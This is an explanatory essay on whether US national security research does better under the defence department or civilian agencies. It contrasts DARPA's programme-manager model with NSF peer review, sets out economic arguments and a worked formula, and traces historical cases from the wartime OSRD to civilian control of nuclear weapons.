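# Where to house national security research: defence departments, civilian science agencies and the DARPA model

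## What defence research agencies, science agencies and the DARPA model are

Governments fund research that they expect to help defend the country, and many do so through several agencies. In the United States the largest funder is the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. Civilian science agencies work beside it, chiefly the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, much of it at universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a far smaller office inside the defence department, draws most of the attention. The department set it up in 1958 as ARPA, and it pays outside teams to attempt technology that may well not work. It has funded work on stealth aircraft, the network that grew into the internet and, from the 1960s on, artificial intelligence.

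The US energy department and the US intelligence agencies each run a version of DARPA, and by 2020 the British government was planning one. These copies are outside the Pentagon, so it matters whether DARPA's record comes from how it manages research or from being part of the defence department.

"National security research" has no precise boundary. Here it means research that a government funds for a security purpose, from weapons and intelligence tools to the science that officials think those will need. The United States has no single science ministry, and most federal research serves the mission of the agency that funds it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Several agencies therefore fund security research. The intelligence community has IARPA, an agency modelled on DARPA, and the Department of Homeland Security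 has had HSARPA. NSF reports that its governing board wants NSF-funded research to serve economic competitiveness and national security. The defence department also funds a good deal of ordinary academic science. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* put the department's share of federal funding for university basic research in metallurgy and materials engineering at 79%.

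### The defence research budget

The department funds research through a budget title called research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). Congress enacted $143.7 billion for it in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the department accounted for half of all federal research and development in 2024. Officials sort the money by numbered codes. Code 6.1 is basic research, 6.2 applied research and 6.3 advanced technology development, and together these make up the "science and technology" budget. Work closer to the battlefield is divided into components and prototypes (6.4), the development and demonstration of whole systems (6.5), and upgrades to systems already in service or cleared for full production (6.7). Code 6.6 covers management support, and 6.8 covers software pilot programmes.

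Science and technology took $18.9 billion in 2025, or 13% of the total, while upgrades under 6.7 took $51.8 billion. NCSES's *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, a table from the federal statistical office for science, gives preliminary figures of about $2.5 billion for basic research and about $6.3 billion for applied research. A study that compares "defence R&D" with "civilian R&D" therefore mostly compares weapons engineering and testing with science, so its result provides little evidence about DARPA.

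DARPA spends almost entirely within codes 6.1 to 6.3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had $3.5 billion in 2021, 3.3% of RDT&E funding but about a fifth of science and technology funding. Only 15% of DARPA's money went to basic research. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force supplied about two thirds of the defence budget's basic research funding in 2025, based on NCSES figures.

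The size of the whole budget does not predict the size of its scientific part. For 2026, the department proposed cutting basic research by 16% while holding RDT&E level. For 2027, it asked for $343.7 billion in RDT&E, including money outside the regular appropriations. Congress had not yet approved that sum when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request.

### The ARPA model

People use "the DARPA model" loosely, often to mean little more than boldness. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) defines it more exactly, by four elements that DARPA shares with ARPA-E, the energy department's copy: organisational flexibility, programmes designed from the bottom up, discretion in choosing projects, and active management of projects once they are under way. All four authors knew ARPA-E closely from working on the National Academies' review of it.

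An agency with organisational flexibility reports to the top of its department, bypassing most of the bureaucracy in between. It also has few layers of management. At DARPA, only the office directors are between about a hundred programme managers and the agency's leadership. The programme managers serve for three to five years, so about a quarter of them turn over each year.

Two special legal powers support this. In 1998 Congress let DARPA hire scientists and engineers directly for terms of up to six years, outside the normal civil service rules and at higher pay. Congress made this power permanent in the defence act for 2017 and raised the limit from 100 such staff to 140 in 2019. The second power, granted in 1989, lets DARPA use "other transactions", agreements that are neither standard contracts nor grants and that fall outside the government's procurement regulations. Congress wanted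 to reach companies that would not or could not work under those regulations. It extended the power to the whole defence department in 1991, and the energy department has it as well. NSF, like DARPA, can borrow professors who stay on their university's payroll. A civilian host can therefore have much of this flexibility if Congress grants it.

In bottom-up programme design, the programme manager conceives the programme and leadership approves or rejects it. The manager usually sets a hard technical target. For example, when ARPA-E opened a programme on electricity storage in 2010, applicants had to show a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below what storage cost at the time.

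Discretion means that the same manager decides whom to recommend for funding. Most science agencies instead rely on peer review, in which outside experts judge proposals. An agency that ranks proposals by average score tends to fund those that no reviewer much dislikes. Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers mark down novel ideas, which is a problem for an agency meant to find them. ARPA-E collects outside reviews but lets its managers depart from them, and about half the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected on scores alone.

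Active management is the element that researchers feel most. After awarding the money, the agency can still change milestones, budgets and deadlines, or cancel the project. One argument against this control is that biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute left free to change direction published more high-impact papers than comparable scientists on government grants with fixed aims. Azoulay and colleagues reply that under the ARPA model the manager, rather than the researcher, does the exploring and is free to try things and fail. The reply is plausible, but it means the model depends heavily on hiring the right hundred managers.

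They also suggest that the four elements work as a set, so an agency that copies only one or two may gain little. When they wrote, nobody had tested this for public research programmes. DARPA's own practice has also varied. In the 1960s and 1990s it issued broad calls and backed people, while under the directors George Heilmeier (1975–1977) and Tony Tether (2001–2008) it relied on milestones and go/no-go reviews.

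The model also does not suit every kind of research. They argue that it needs a mission with measurable goals, a technology that exists in some form but is still young, and obstacles that keep private firms from completing the work. Research with no practical goal does not meet the first condition, whichever department funds it.

### The life of a DARPA programme

DARPA begins a programme by recruiting someone to manage it. Serving managers look for strong researchers and encourage them to apply, and recruits come from universities, companies and other parts of government. Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, came from oil and gas exploration. In evidence for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *A new UK research funding agency* (2020), he said that staff have their leaving dates printed on their badges.

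The new manager then looks for a capability that the military would want and that nobody is seriously pursuing. This takes months of talking to military liaison officers, visiting laboratories and bringing together scientists who do not usually meet. One manager told Business North Carolina (2025) that a problem that needs only money and hard work is not a DARPA problem.

To pitch a programme, managers then have to answer a set of questions that Heilmeier wrote down in the 1970s. Windham and Van Atta's *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* gives them in full. Managers must state their aim without jargon, then explain how people do it now, where that falls short, what is new in their approach, who would care if it worked and what difference it would make. They must also set out the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the midway and final tests that would show success. Highnam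 called framing a programme and getting it approved the creative act in the DARPA model. At ARPA-E this stage can take 18 months of a three-year term. An approved DARPA programme typically has tens of millions of dollars, lasts three to five years and pays several teams to try different routes to the same goal.

The manager now publishes a call, known as a broad agency announcement. Under DARPA's rules for its staff (DARPA, 2023), a call must describe a research problem on which different approaches are likely, and DARPA may not use one to order specific hardware. The call must also state the criteria for judging proposals, which always include technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and realistic costs. Around this time DARPA often holds a "proposers day", where the manager explains the problem and possible partners find each other. Many calls also invite short abstracts. The manager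 has 30 days to tell each applicant whether a full proposal is worth writing, but applicants who are discouraged can normally submit one anyway.

DARPA differs most from a science agency in how it chooses teams, a process in which its programme managers have wide discretion. DARPA has the "peer or scientific review process" that federal rules require, but the manager picks the reviewers, who must be government employees, and is normally one of them. Outside experts may comment only on the parts of a proposal that the manager sends them. If DARPA expects any award above $2 million, three reviewers must read every proposal. Otherwise, the manager can be the only reviewer if the office director agrees. Reviews should generally take no more than two weeks. A manager who disagrees with a reviewer can overrule the verdict but must give the reasons in writing. The office director then examines the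 recommendations and decides what to fund.

Once work starts, the teams report every quarter, and at DARPA they also present their results to one another. Continued funding depends on progress towards milestones that the manager set before the programme began. DARPA has no laboratories of its own to keep busy, so when a project fails it can move the funds elsewhere. Managers do not usually stop projects, however. In Azoulay and colleagues' figures for ARPA-E, managers expanded budgets and timetables more often than they cut them, though projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. A successful programme may lead to a successor, usually under a new manager with a harder target, and some lines of work have continued this way for decades.

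The last step is the handover, which DARPA calls transition. DARPA stops at proof of concept, and someone else, such as an armed service or a private company, has to develop, buy or use the result. Windham and Van Atta say this step is often difficult even within the defence department, because a new capability tends to disrupt the way a service already operates. The Air Force adopted stealth aircraft and drones after senior defence officials pushed it to.

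### The path of an NSF grant

An NSF grant usually starts with a researcher's idea. NSF announces a funding opportunity, often a broad one, and its published timeline allows 90 days for writing a proposal. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, reads the proposal and sends it to outside experts. NSF traditionally used three to ten of them, who either wrote separate reviews or met as a panel. Reviewers judge the proposal's intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", or benefit to society.

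The programme officer then weighs the reviews and recommends an award or a refusal to the division director. NSF tells officers to consider the balance of the whole portfolio too, including risky work that might transform a field. But the Congressional Research Service, contrasting NSF with DARPA in 2021, wrote that NSF's officers generally inherit their programmes, must use peer review panels and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. NSF allows six months for review and recommendation, then 30 days for the grants office. After that the researcher largely runs the project, and NSF does not redirect it each quarter towards a target.

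In a December 2025 memo to staff, NSF (2025) cut the minimum from three reviews to two and let officers recommend an award without a panel discussion. It cited a smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. The memo lets NSF's own staff write one of the two reviews, but only in rare cases where the search for outside reviewers fails. The public version, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), says only that staff can conduct reviews. The National Science Board's *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025) had endorsed competition with expert review as the best way to award funds, while asking NSF to give its programme directors as much decision-making power as possible. NSF has moved a little towards DARPA in how it selects projects, but it has not adopted DARPA's practice of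 setting a technical target and steering teams towards it.

### Host and method

DARPA and NSF differ both in their host department, meaning the ministry or agency responsible for the research, and in how they manage the research, and these two things can vary independently.

| Host | ARPA model | Conventional management |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department | DARPA | Office of Naval Research; Army Research Laboratory |
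| Civilian department or agency | ARPA-E | Ordinary NSF grants |

The Office of Naval Research funds science for the Navy, and the Army Research Laboratory does research for the Army. DARPA is also part of the defence department, but it sits outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, and its director reports through the department's civilian research leadership. The department set it up this way from the start, partly because many blamed rivalry between the services for the Soviet lead in space. DARPA can therefore pursue ideas that no service has asked for, including some that would change what a service does. William Bonvillian, a historian of the agency at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that DARPA was an island with a bridge, meaning that it was protected from the Pentagon's bureaucracy but tied closely to the Secretary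 of Defense.

This complicates any comparison along the top row. If DARPA does better than a service laboratory, the cause may be its method or its distance from the services.

The agencies in the left-hand column are also hard to compare. DARPA and ARPA-E share roughly the same method, but DARPA's budget is about ten times larger, and its parent department buys technology. The energy department, as Bonvillian pointed out, is not going to buy the solar panels or batteries that ARPA-E helps to invent. The parent department can also change the method. Azoulay and colleagues think ARPA-E collects outside reviews because clean energy is more exposed to political attack than defence is. IARPA is another useful case because it has a security mission and a method close to DARPA's but answers to the Director of National Intelligence.

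DARPA and NSF differ in both host and method, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The narrower question is whether research with a security purpose does better under a defence department than under a civilian one when the method is the same. "Better" could mean that the armed forces adopt more of the results, or that people outside the military benefit more, and a host that helps with one of these may not help with the other.

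## Theory: why the host department might matter

In March 2006, before Congress created ARPA-E, the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on whether a copy of DARPA would work in the energy department. David Mowery, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted it, arguing that DARPA had a customer, a purchasing budget and political support that an energy agency would lack. DARPA owed all of these to its place in defence, so his objection to ARPA-E is also an argument for keeping security research in a defence department.

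### A customer with money to spend

DARPA works for the uniformed services, which have a clear mission, and its parent department can buy what the research produces. Mowery thought this purchasing mattered most. The first version of a new technology is usually expensive, unreliable and awkward to use. It improves as people use it, because they learn to run and repair it and manufacturers find out what is wrong. Somebody therefore has to buy the early version, and since the late 1940s the defence department had done so for semiconductors and computer hardware. It paid high prices, so new suppliers soon made a profit, and it bought enough for them to learn to make the product more cheaply. As prices fell and designs improved, civilian customers began to buy too. If Mowery is right, military purchasing helped civilians as well as the armed forces, and a government does not always have to choose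 between the two.

Steven Chu, a physicist who represented the National Academies committee that had proposed ARPA-E, saw less of a contrast. He told the U.S. House of Representatives that the defence department rarely builds anything itself. Defence companies turn DARPA's results into products that they hope the department will buy, he said, much as energy companies could do with ARPA-E's results. That is true, but a defence company knows who its buyer will be and can ask what it wants, while an energy company has to guess what many utilities and households will pay for.

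Pierre Azoulay, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who co-wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research*, made a milder version of Mowery's point in April 2021, when he gave evidence to British MPs on the bill to create ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA. He said that "to some extent" DARPA's projects have one customer, though he expected the two DARPA leaders beside him to call this an oversimplification (Hansard, 2021). ARPA-E's results have to fit into an energy system made up of many organisations with different interests, so ARPA-E set up a team to help its researchers reach the market. Azoulay warned that such a team needs plenty of projects in related fields, which an agency with scattered interests will struggle to provide. Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, said that some of DARPA's results reach the military less directly, through commercial companies that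 later sell the technology back to it.

Azoulay and colleagues had already disputed Mowery's claim that a single customer was essential to DARPA's success. In DARPA's early years the military was the main customer for computers and microprocessors, but it now accounts for a very small part of demand. DARPA still needs to influence these technologies and has had to find ways that do not rely on military purchasing. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the military's clear mission matters more to DARPA than its role as a customer.

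This reply is only partly convincing. Armed forces are still almost the only buyers of missiles and stealth aircraft, so Mowery's argument is no weaker for those. In computing, DARPA has carried on without a dominant military buyer, but Azoulay and colleagues do not show that it has done as well as before. If they are right, the case for a defence host is weaker, because Congress can give a civilian agency a mission by law. It did so for ARPA-E, whose statutory goals are lower energy imports, lower greenhouse gas emissions and greater energy efficiency. These goals can conflict. Burning more domestic coal, for example, might reduce imports while raising emissions. Congress can leave such conflicts unresolved in a statute, but a customer has to settle them when it decides what to buy.

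Mowery was comparing defence with energy. Unlike energy research, security research has the armed forces or the intelligence agencies as its main customer, whichever department funds it. An outside organisation can serve such a customer, as in Chu's example of In-Q-Tel, which acts as a venture capital firm for the US intelligence agencies and works to their well-specified needs. But a civilian host lacks a buyer that already feels some responsibility for the research, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted Britain's new agency to have a client department.

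### Closeness to the armed forces

A defence host also makes it easier for programme managers to talk to the people who will use the technology. DARPA's managers ask whether anyone in the services would adopt a result, or might eventually be willing to. Its leaders regularly ask senior civilian officials and the heads of the services which programmes look useful. DARPA also borrows military staff to audit its contracts, and it looks for auditors who understand the technology. The same officers would have less reason to make time for a manager at a civilian agency.

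*NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, a chapter by Piore, Colatat and Reynolds in the book that Windham and Van Atta edited with William Bonvillian, examines how much this closeness matters. It draws on interviews with 22 MIT faculty members and 12 current or former managers and officials from the funding agencies. The interviewees repeatedly called the military mission central to DARPA's success, especially when discussing whether the energy department could copy DARPA. The authors struggled to see why, because much of DARPA's research was so far from use that almost any technology could have qualified as military, and much of it had no obvious supporters in the services. They eventually accepted the claim because so many people made it. This is weak evidence, since most of the interviewees knew DARPA from the inside and none had seen the same agency under a different department.

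A defence department can also give programme managers access to classified information, which they may need to connect a funding decision to a particular military need. Researchers usually do not need this access, and Azoulay and colleagues report that DARPA-funded teams do not typically hold security clearances. A civilian agency could therefore get most of the benefit by clearing a few managers, if the armed forces were willing to share secrets with them. This would not be enough for research that is itself secret, because the laboratories and contract staff would also need clearance.

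A research agency close to the armed forces also hears about their immediate problems. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, defence officials asked DARPA to help detect roadside bombs and improve battlefield communications. During the Vietnam War, ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had moved money from long-term research towards military applications. After 2001 its director, Tony Tether, concentrated on moving discoveries into military use, and the share of its funding going to university researchers halved while its total budget stayed level.

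A civilian host would have protected the long-term research better in each of these periods, but it is less clear whether that would have been a good thing. Soldiers were dying from roadside bombs, and an agency that ignores requests for help with such problems may find the services less interested in its other work. The contact that helps research results reach the armed forces also lets them ask for something else, so a government cannot easily get that help without also exposing the agency to these requests.

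### Political protection

Most risky projects fail, and those that succeed may take longer than a politician's term in office. Patrick Windham writes in his chapter of *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* that a US agency funding such projects faces political leaders who want quick results, rejected applicants who complain to Congress, and other agencies that see it as a rival for funds. He thinks DARPA has survived because it has an important defence role and a record of success, and because it does not threaten other agencies' research budgets. Of these reasons, only the defence role clearly depends on which department hosts the agency.

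Mowery thought that role was very valuable. He told the U.S. House of Representatives that Americans had broadly agreed since the 1950s on foreign threats and how to respond to them, so defence research policy had been fairly stable. Companies could invest in developing the results without expecting the government to lose interest. Energy policy had changed repeatedly with the price of oil and the party in power, which made similar investments in energy riskier. On this view, political support protects the agency's budget and also encourages private firms to invest in later development.

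ARPA-E's use of outside reviewers is the best evidence that a civilian host changes how an agency behaves. Azoulay and colleagues attribute the practice to the political vulnerability of clean energy, but do not test this explanation. The reviews seem to have had limited effect on decisions, since ARPA-E's managers have felt free to fund projects that scored badly. ARPA-E also built political support of its own. According to Windham, it invested in a range of fields that people cared about, gave unsuccessful applicants useful advice and worked hard to convince the rest of the energy department that it was a partner.

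DARPA's tolerance of failure may come as much from its method as from its host department. In slides published by ITIF, a Washington think tank, a DARPA manager from the 1990s describes being able to "place bets with enormous risk, and very few penalties of failing". One reason is that managers leave after a few years and, as Azoulay and colleagues point out, a failed programme does not necessarily harm its manager's next career move. ARPA-E's managers also serve short terms, so they should have some of the same freedom.

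Mowery's argument also leaves open whether voters and legislators support research because it protects the country or because the Pentagon asks for it. In the first case, a civilian agency with a security mission might enjoy much of the same political protection. In the second, research would lose that protection if it moved out of the Pentagon.

### Openness and spillovers

Supporters of a civilian host emphasise the benefits of research outside the armed forces. When scientists can publish freely, other people can use their results. A firm that develops a classified product may be unable to adapt it for other industries or sell it abroad, which limits the spillover (the benefit to people other than the research's intended users). An agency that does not require clearances or military connections can also draw on more researchers, including foreigners and people who object to working for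 the military, which should improve the odds of technical success.

These advantages depend on the conditions attached to the money, and a defence department can choose to attach few, as it already pays for a lot of open university science. The difference between hosts should therefore be small for basic research and grow as a project approaches a working weapon. A defence host can also pursue civilian benefits deliberately. In the late 1980s, DARPA gave $100 million a year to SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American semiconductor companies that wanted to catch up with Japanese manufacturers.

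Piore and colleagues provide a rough check by matching MIT's research awards from 1997 to 2008 with the patents that resulted. About 13% of DARPA's awards led to at least one patent, against 3% of NSF's. The rates for Navy, Army and Air Force awards were all between 3% and 5%, which suggests that the defence host was not the reason for DARPA's lead. Award size explains part of the lead, because DARPA's average award was nearly four times as large as NSF's. DARPA spent slightly more per patent, at $7.1 million against NSF's $6.5 million.

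The paper calls these results preliminary, and DARPA rejects patents as a measure of its work. A patent also does not show that anyone used the invention. Still, the figures give no sign that defence money in itself produces many more or many fewer patents than civilian money. Economists have measured spillovers more directly by studying whole research budgets.

### When the ARPA model fits

A government also has to decide whether a piece of research suits the ARPA model. Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for this, and none of them refers to a department.

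The research must serve a mission with measurable goals, such as ARPA-E's cost target for storing electricity. The authors doubt that the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health qualifies, because its aim of transforming understanding of the human brain is not measurable.

The technology must be at an early stage. A technology's performance, plotted against the effort people have put into it, often follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as the technology approaches its limits. The ARPA model suits the bottom of the curve, where few people have explored the technology and it has plenty of room to improve. A programme to refine an established product would waste the model's capacity to fund risky research.

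Finally, something must be stopping private firms from taking the idea to market. Energy inventions often need a lot of capital for demonstration plants and have to compete with established suppliers from the start. In drug development, by contrast, a start-up can take a new medicine through early trials and then sell itself to a larger company that knows how to bring it to market. In defence, firms invest too little because national security benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, and because secrecy can prevent firms from finding other customers.

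A defence department has some advantage on the first condition, because most people accept its mission. It makes no obvious difference to the second. It can help with the third by buying the product, or hurt by classifying it. Much defence work does not meet all three conditions. Upgrading an aircraft already in service, for example, has a clear purpose and a ready buyer, but the technology is near the top of the curve, and moving the work to DARPA would not make it suitable for the ARPA model.

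### When to leave scientists in control

Economists have also asked when a funder should tell scientists what to do. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built a mathematical model of an idea that must pass through several stages before it earns anything. At each stage, scientists can do the practical work that advances the idea or something that interests them more. Universities let them choose, while firms can order them to do the practical work but must pay them extra for giving up the choice.

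Suppose practical work at some stage succeeds with probability q, and success is worth W because it opens the way to the next stage. A scientist who would rather do something else demands extra pay of z to do the practical work. Let m be the probability that a scientist who is free to choose would do the practical work anyway. Ordering scientists to do it then changes what they do only in the remaining 1 − m of cases, so it raises the expected payoff by (1 − m)qW and the expected wage bill by (1 − m)z. Giving orders is therefore worthwhile when qW is greater than z.

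W is small at the beginning, when many later stages could still fail, and it grows as the idea approaches the market. The model therefore implies a single best time to switch from freedom to direction, and no reason to switch back. The paper gives the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if it passes ten stages. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with the $10 billion, so the firm should direct everyone to the task. At the first stage, if the other nine have only a one in a thousand chance of all succeeding, success is worth about $10 million. It may then be better to pay academics $100,000 a year and let them choose their own work than to pay scientists $200,000 to work as directed.

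Moving research from universities to firms too soon can lower the chance of a finished product. In a numerical example with eight stages, Aghion and colleagues find it best to leave scientists free for three stages and direct them for the last five. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance of a finished product falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, because the firm has to pay higher wages and hires too few scientists. The example assumes that academic scientists cost nothing, which exaggerates the advantage of universities. There is some evidence for the wage gap. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found salary differences of roughly 20% to 30% between jobs with and without scientific freedom. In another version of the model, scientists who stray from the original project sometimes start new lines of research, which strengthens the case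 for switching later.

This seems to contradict Azoulay and colleagues, who recommend close management for early technologies, but the two papers use "early" differently. Aghion and colleagues count the stages left before an idea pays off, and an idea at their first stage may not yet involve any technology. The ARPA model begins later, when a crude version of the technology exists and someone can specify a target for it. Its programme managers also do the exploring that Aghion and colleagues leave to the scientist.

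The model compares universities with firms, so it bears more on how research is directed than on which department hosts it. The defence department can give scientists freedom through ordinary research grants, and ARPA-E directs them from a civilian department. The host could still matter because freedom has value only if scientists believe it will last. In the model, universities are useful because, unlike firms, they can promise not to interfere. MIT researchers told Piore and colleagues that DARPA under Tether had ended contracts when its budget tightened, for reasons unrelated to their work. Several then took care not to depend too heavily on one agency. They regarded NSF money as secure once they had won it. A defence department that wants to support very early research has to convince scientists that it will keep its promises during a war or a budget squeeze.

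### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these arguments pull against each other. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

Value = p(aU + S) − C

Here p is the chance that the research succeeds technically, and a is the chance that the armed forces then adopt the result. U is the value to the armed forces of a result they adopt, S is the spillover from a technical success, and C is the cost. U, S and C are in the same units, say millions of dollars.

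| Case | p | a | U | S | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence host | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Civilian host | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Civilian host with better adoption | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 140 |
| Civilian host with better researchers | 0.24 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 140 |

Under the starting assumptions, the defence host has the higher expected benefit, even though the civilian host produces three times the spillover. Either of two changes would let the civilian host match it. It could raise the chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.3, perhaps by finding a committed customer in the armed forces, or a wider choice of researchers could raise the chance of technical success from 0.2 to 0.24.

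Which host is better depends heavily on U. When p and C are the same for both hosts, the defence host is better if its lead in adoption, multiplied by U, exceeds its shortfall in spillovers. In the first two rows the lead is 0.3 and the shortfall is 400, so the civilian host would be better if U were below about 1,333. This suggests that a defence host suits technology that is very valuable to the armed forces but has little value to anyone else, while a civilian host suits technology with modest military value and many other uses.

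The formula treats adoption and spillover as separate, but they may be linked. If Mowery is right that military orders make new products cheaper for civilians, S should rise with a, and the defence host gains. But if adoption brings secrecy, S should fall as a rises. The formula also gives no value to failed projects, although they can train people and rule out bad ideas.

Researchers can estimate some of these quantities much better than others. They can take C from budgets. Historians and agencies can get a rough figure for a by tracing weapons back to the research behind them or following programmes forward to their users, although agencies remember their successes best. Statistical studies can estimate S, but usually as an average for a whole research budget rather than for one agency. The chance of technical success is difficult to measure at DARPA because, as Piore and colleagues found,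 the agency tends to redefine a struggling project instead of declaring it a failure, and it refuses to estimate a success rate. U is the hardest to measure, since deterrence and lives saved in battle have no market price. To choose a host, however, a government needs to know only whether this military value is large enough for the difference in adoption to outweigh the difference in spillovers.

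## Historical cases: research moved between defence and civilian control, 1944 to 1972

In the middle of the twentieth century the US government repeatedly moved security research between military and civilian organisations. Civilian scientists ran much of the weapons research during the Second World War. After the war the armed forces took most of it back, a civilian commission took over nuclear weapons, and a new civilian agency took over space exploration. In 1972 ARPA handed a group of university laboratories to NSF.

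These moves changed the host and left the research largely the same, but a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Budgets, wars and governments changed at the same time, and the armed forces usually kept the work they valued most. The cases are more useful for showing which arrangements could work at all, and why people chose or rejected them.

### The wartime research office

In June 1940, with France about to fall, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran a private research organisation called the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee of scientists to work on weapons. His National Defense Research Committee took charge of the government's small uranium project and removed its military members. The uranium group had depended on the military for funds. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the atomic bomb, the new committee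 had more influence because it didn't depend on military funding.

A year later the committee became part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had its own budget and a place in the White House organisation. OSRD spent nearly half a billion dollars through 2,300 contracts with 321 companies and 142 universities and other non-profit organisations (Blevins, *NSF and postwar US science*, 2020). Research that it organised contributed to battlefield radar, large supplies of penicillin and the atomic bomb, and economists have since estimated its effect on later invention.

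OSRD showed that an organisation outside the military departments can develop weapons that the armed forces use. But it worked in unusual conditions. The services were fighting a war and had strong reason to try new equipment, Bush could go directly to the president, and many senior scientists worked without pay. OSRD also began handing the bomb project to the Army in 1942, when the project needed enormous factories.

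Bush wanted Congress to design a new permanent civilian agency for military research rather than keep OSRD running after the war. When President Truman asked OSRD to carry on until Congress created a permanent agency, Bush replied that its scientists had volunteered only for the war, and that conflict-of-interest laws could prevent a peacetime agency from relying on unpaid experts in the same way.

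### The Research Board for National Security

The armed forces also wanted to keep the scientists. In April 1944 the secretaries of War and the Navy called a conference on postwar research, then appointed a committee under Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric. In September the committee recommended a permanent, independent federal agency called the Research Board for National Security. The board would have twenty officers and twenty civilians as members, and would pay outside institutions to do long-range research.

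The committee expected Congress to be slow, so it also asked for a temporary version at the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of eminent scientists that advises the government. The Academy had set this up by February 1945 under Karl Compton, the president of MIT. Time magazine reported that the two secretaries called it "of supreme importance".

The National Academies' *The Postwar Organization of Science* describes the dispute that followed over who should control the board and its money. All sides accepted that civilian scientists should have a part in weapons research. Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, hoped the board would stay at the Academy permanently, and warned that an agency created in haste would be very hard to change or abolish. The Army agreed with Jewett because it feared that an independent agency would weaken its authority over its own weapons. Most of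 the Navy's representatives wanted the independent agency because they thought a board funded from the services' budgets could lose its money whenever a new secretary lost interest.

Harold Smith, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, made the most important objection when he told Roosevelt that the board would direct weapons research without being responsible to any part of the government, because the Academy guarded its private status. On 31 March 1945 Roosevelt barred the services from transferring money to the Academy for the board, and Truman upheld the decision in June.

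The secretaries revived the board in October as an advisory body. In December the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, ruled that officers could not serve on an Academy board. The Academy knew that without officers the board would have no leverage in disputes with the services' own research organisations, and the board closed in March 1946. It had planned to start with a $17 million programme.

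The Academy's history attributes the failure largely to misunderstanding, but Smith seems to have understood the plan quite well. He objected to private control, which Wilson's independent federal agency would have avoided. The board never ran a research programme, so its failure is not evidence about whether civilians would have managed one well. But the episode gives some support to the idea that a research agency needs to be close to the armed forces, since even the Academy thought a board of civilians alone would be ignored.

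### Vannevar Bush's foundation and what replaced it

While the board was failing, Bush was working on a much larger plan. His July 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, proposed a single foundation to support research in universities and other private institutions. The foundation would have had five divisions, including one for national defence. Bush argued that government could best help industrial research by funding basic science and training scientists (quoted in NSF, 2023).

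Bush thought that a research agency should get its money directly from Congress and that no organisation with other responsibilities should direct its work. This ruled out a host such as the War Department, whose main job was to run an army. According to *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past* (Mills, 2021), Bush accepted that the military would do some research but wanted most federal research in civilian hands, and he worried that defence research would be too narrowly practical.

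Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had a rival plan for a national science foundation. He wanted more applied research, a wider geographical spread of funds and a director appointed by the president, while Bush wanted scientists to have more control. Yet Kilgore's draft also included a committee on defence research and made the foundation responsible for coordinating research in the military services. Both plans would have given a civilian agency a large part in military research. The fight over patents, the social sciences, geography and political control delayed both.

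Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation (NSF), and Truman vetoed one version of the bill. Meanwhile, in the summer of 1946, Congress created the Office of Naval Research without opposition, and the War Department set up its own research division. By 1949–50 the defence department and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90% of a federal research and development budget of about $1 billion. NSF was established in 1950 with a first budget of $225,000. Under the law, it was to help secure the national defence, but it did not get the military research programme that Vannevar Bush had planned.

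The armed forces became the main funders largely because they were ready first, not because anyone had compared the two hosts and found the military one better. The outbreak of the Korean War then helped keep NSF small. The Bureau of the Budget still hoped NSF would evaluate research across the government, including the military's, and eliminate duplication. Alan Waterman, NSF's first director, refused. Blevins explains that Waterman and NSF's board argued that NSF had no legal authority to direct other agencies, and they knew such a small organisation would struggle to do so.

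Waterman had been the first chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. At NSF he organised grants around the belief that scientists knew best how to conduct research, and the agency relied on outside scientists to judge proposals. His career is limited evidence that people can bring ideas about managing research from a military agency to a civilian one.

### Nuclear weapons under a civilian commission

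Nuclear weapons research moved the other way, from military to civilian control, and it remains the main exception to the rule that weapons research belongs to a defence department. Scientists and officials began planning for postwar nuclear research in the summer of 1944, according to *The Manhattan Project*. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold the top posts in a new atomic agency. Many scientists from the bomb project campaigned against it because they feared military control and continued secrecy. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill for a civilian agency, after adding a committee through which the armed forces could give their views and appeal against decisions.

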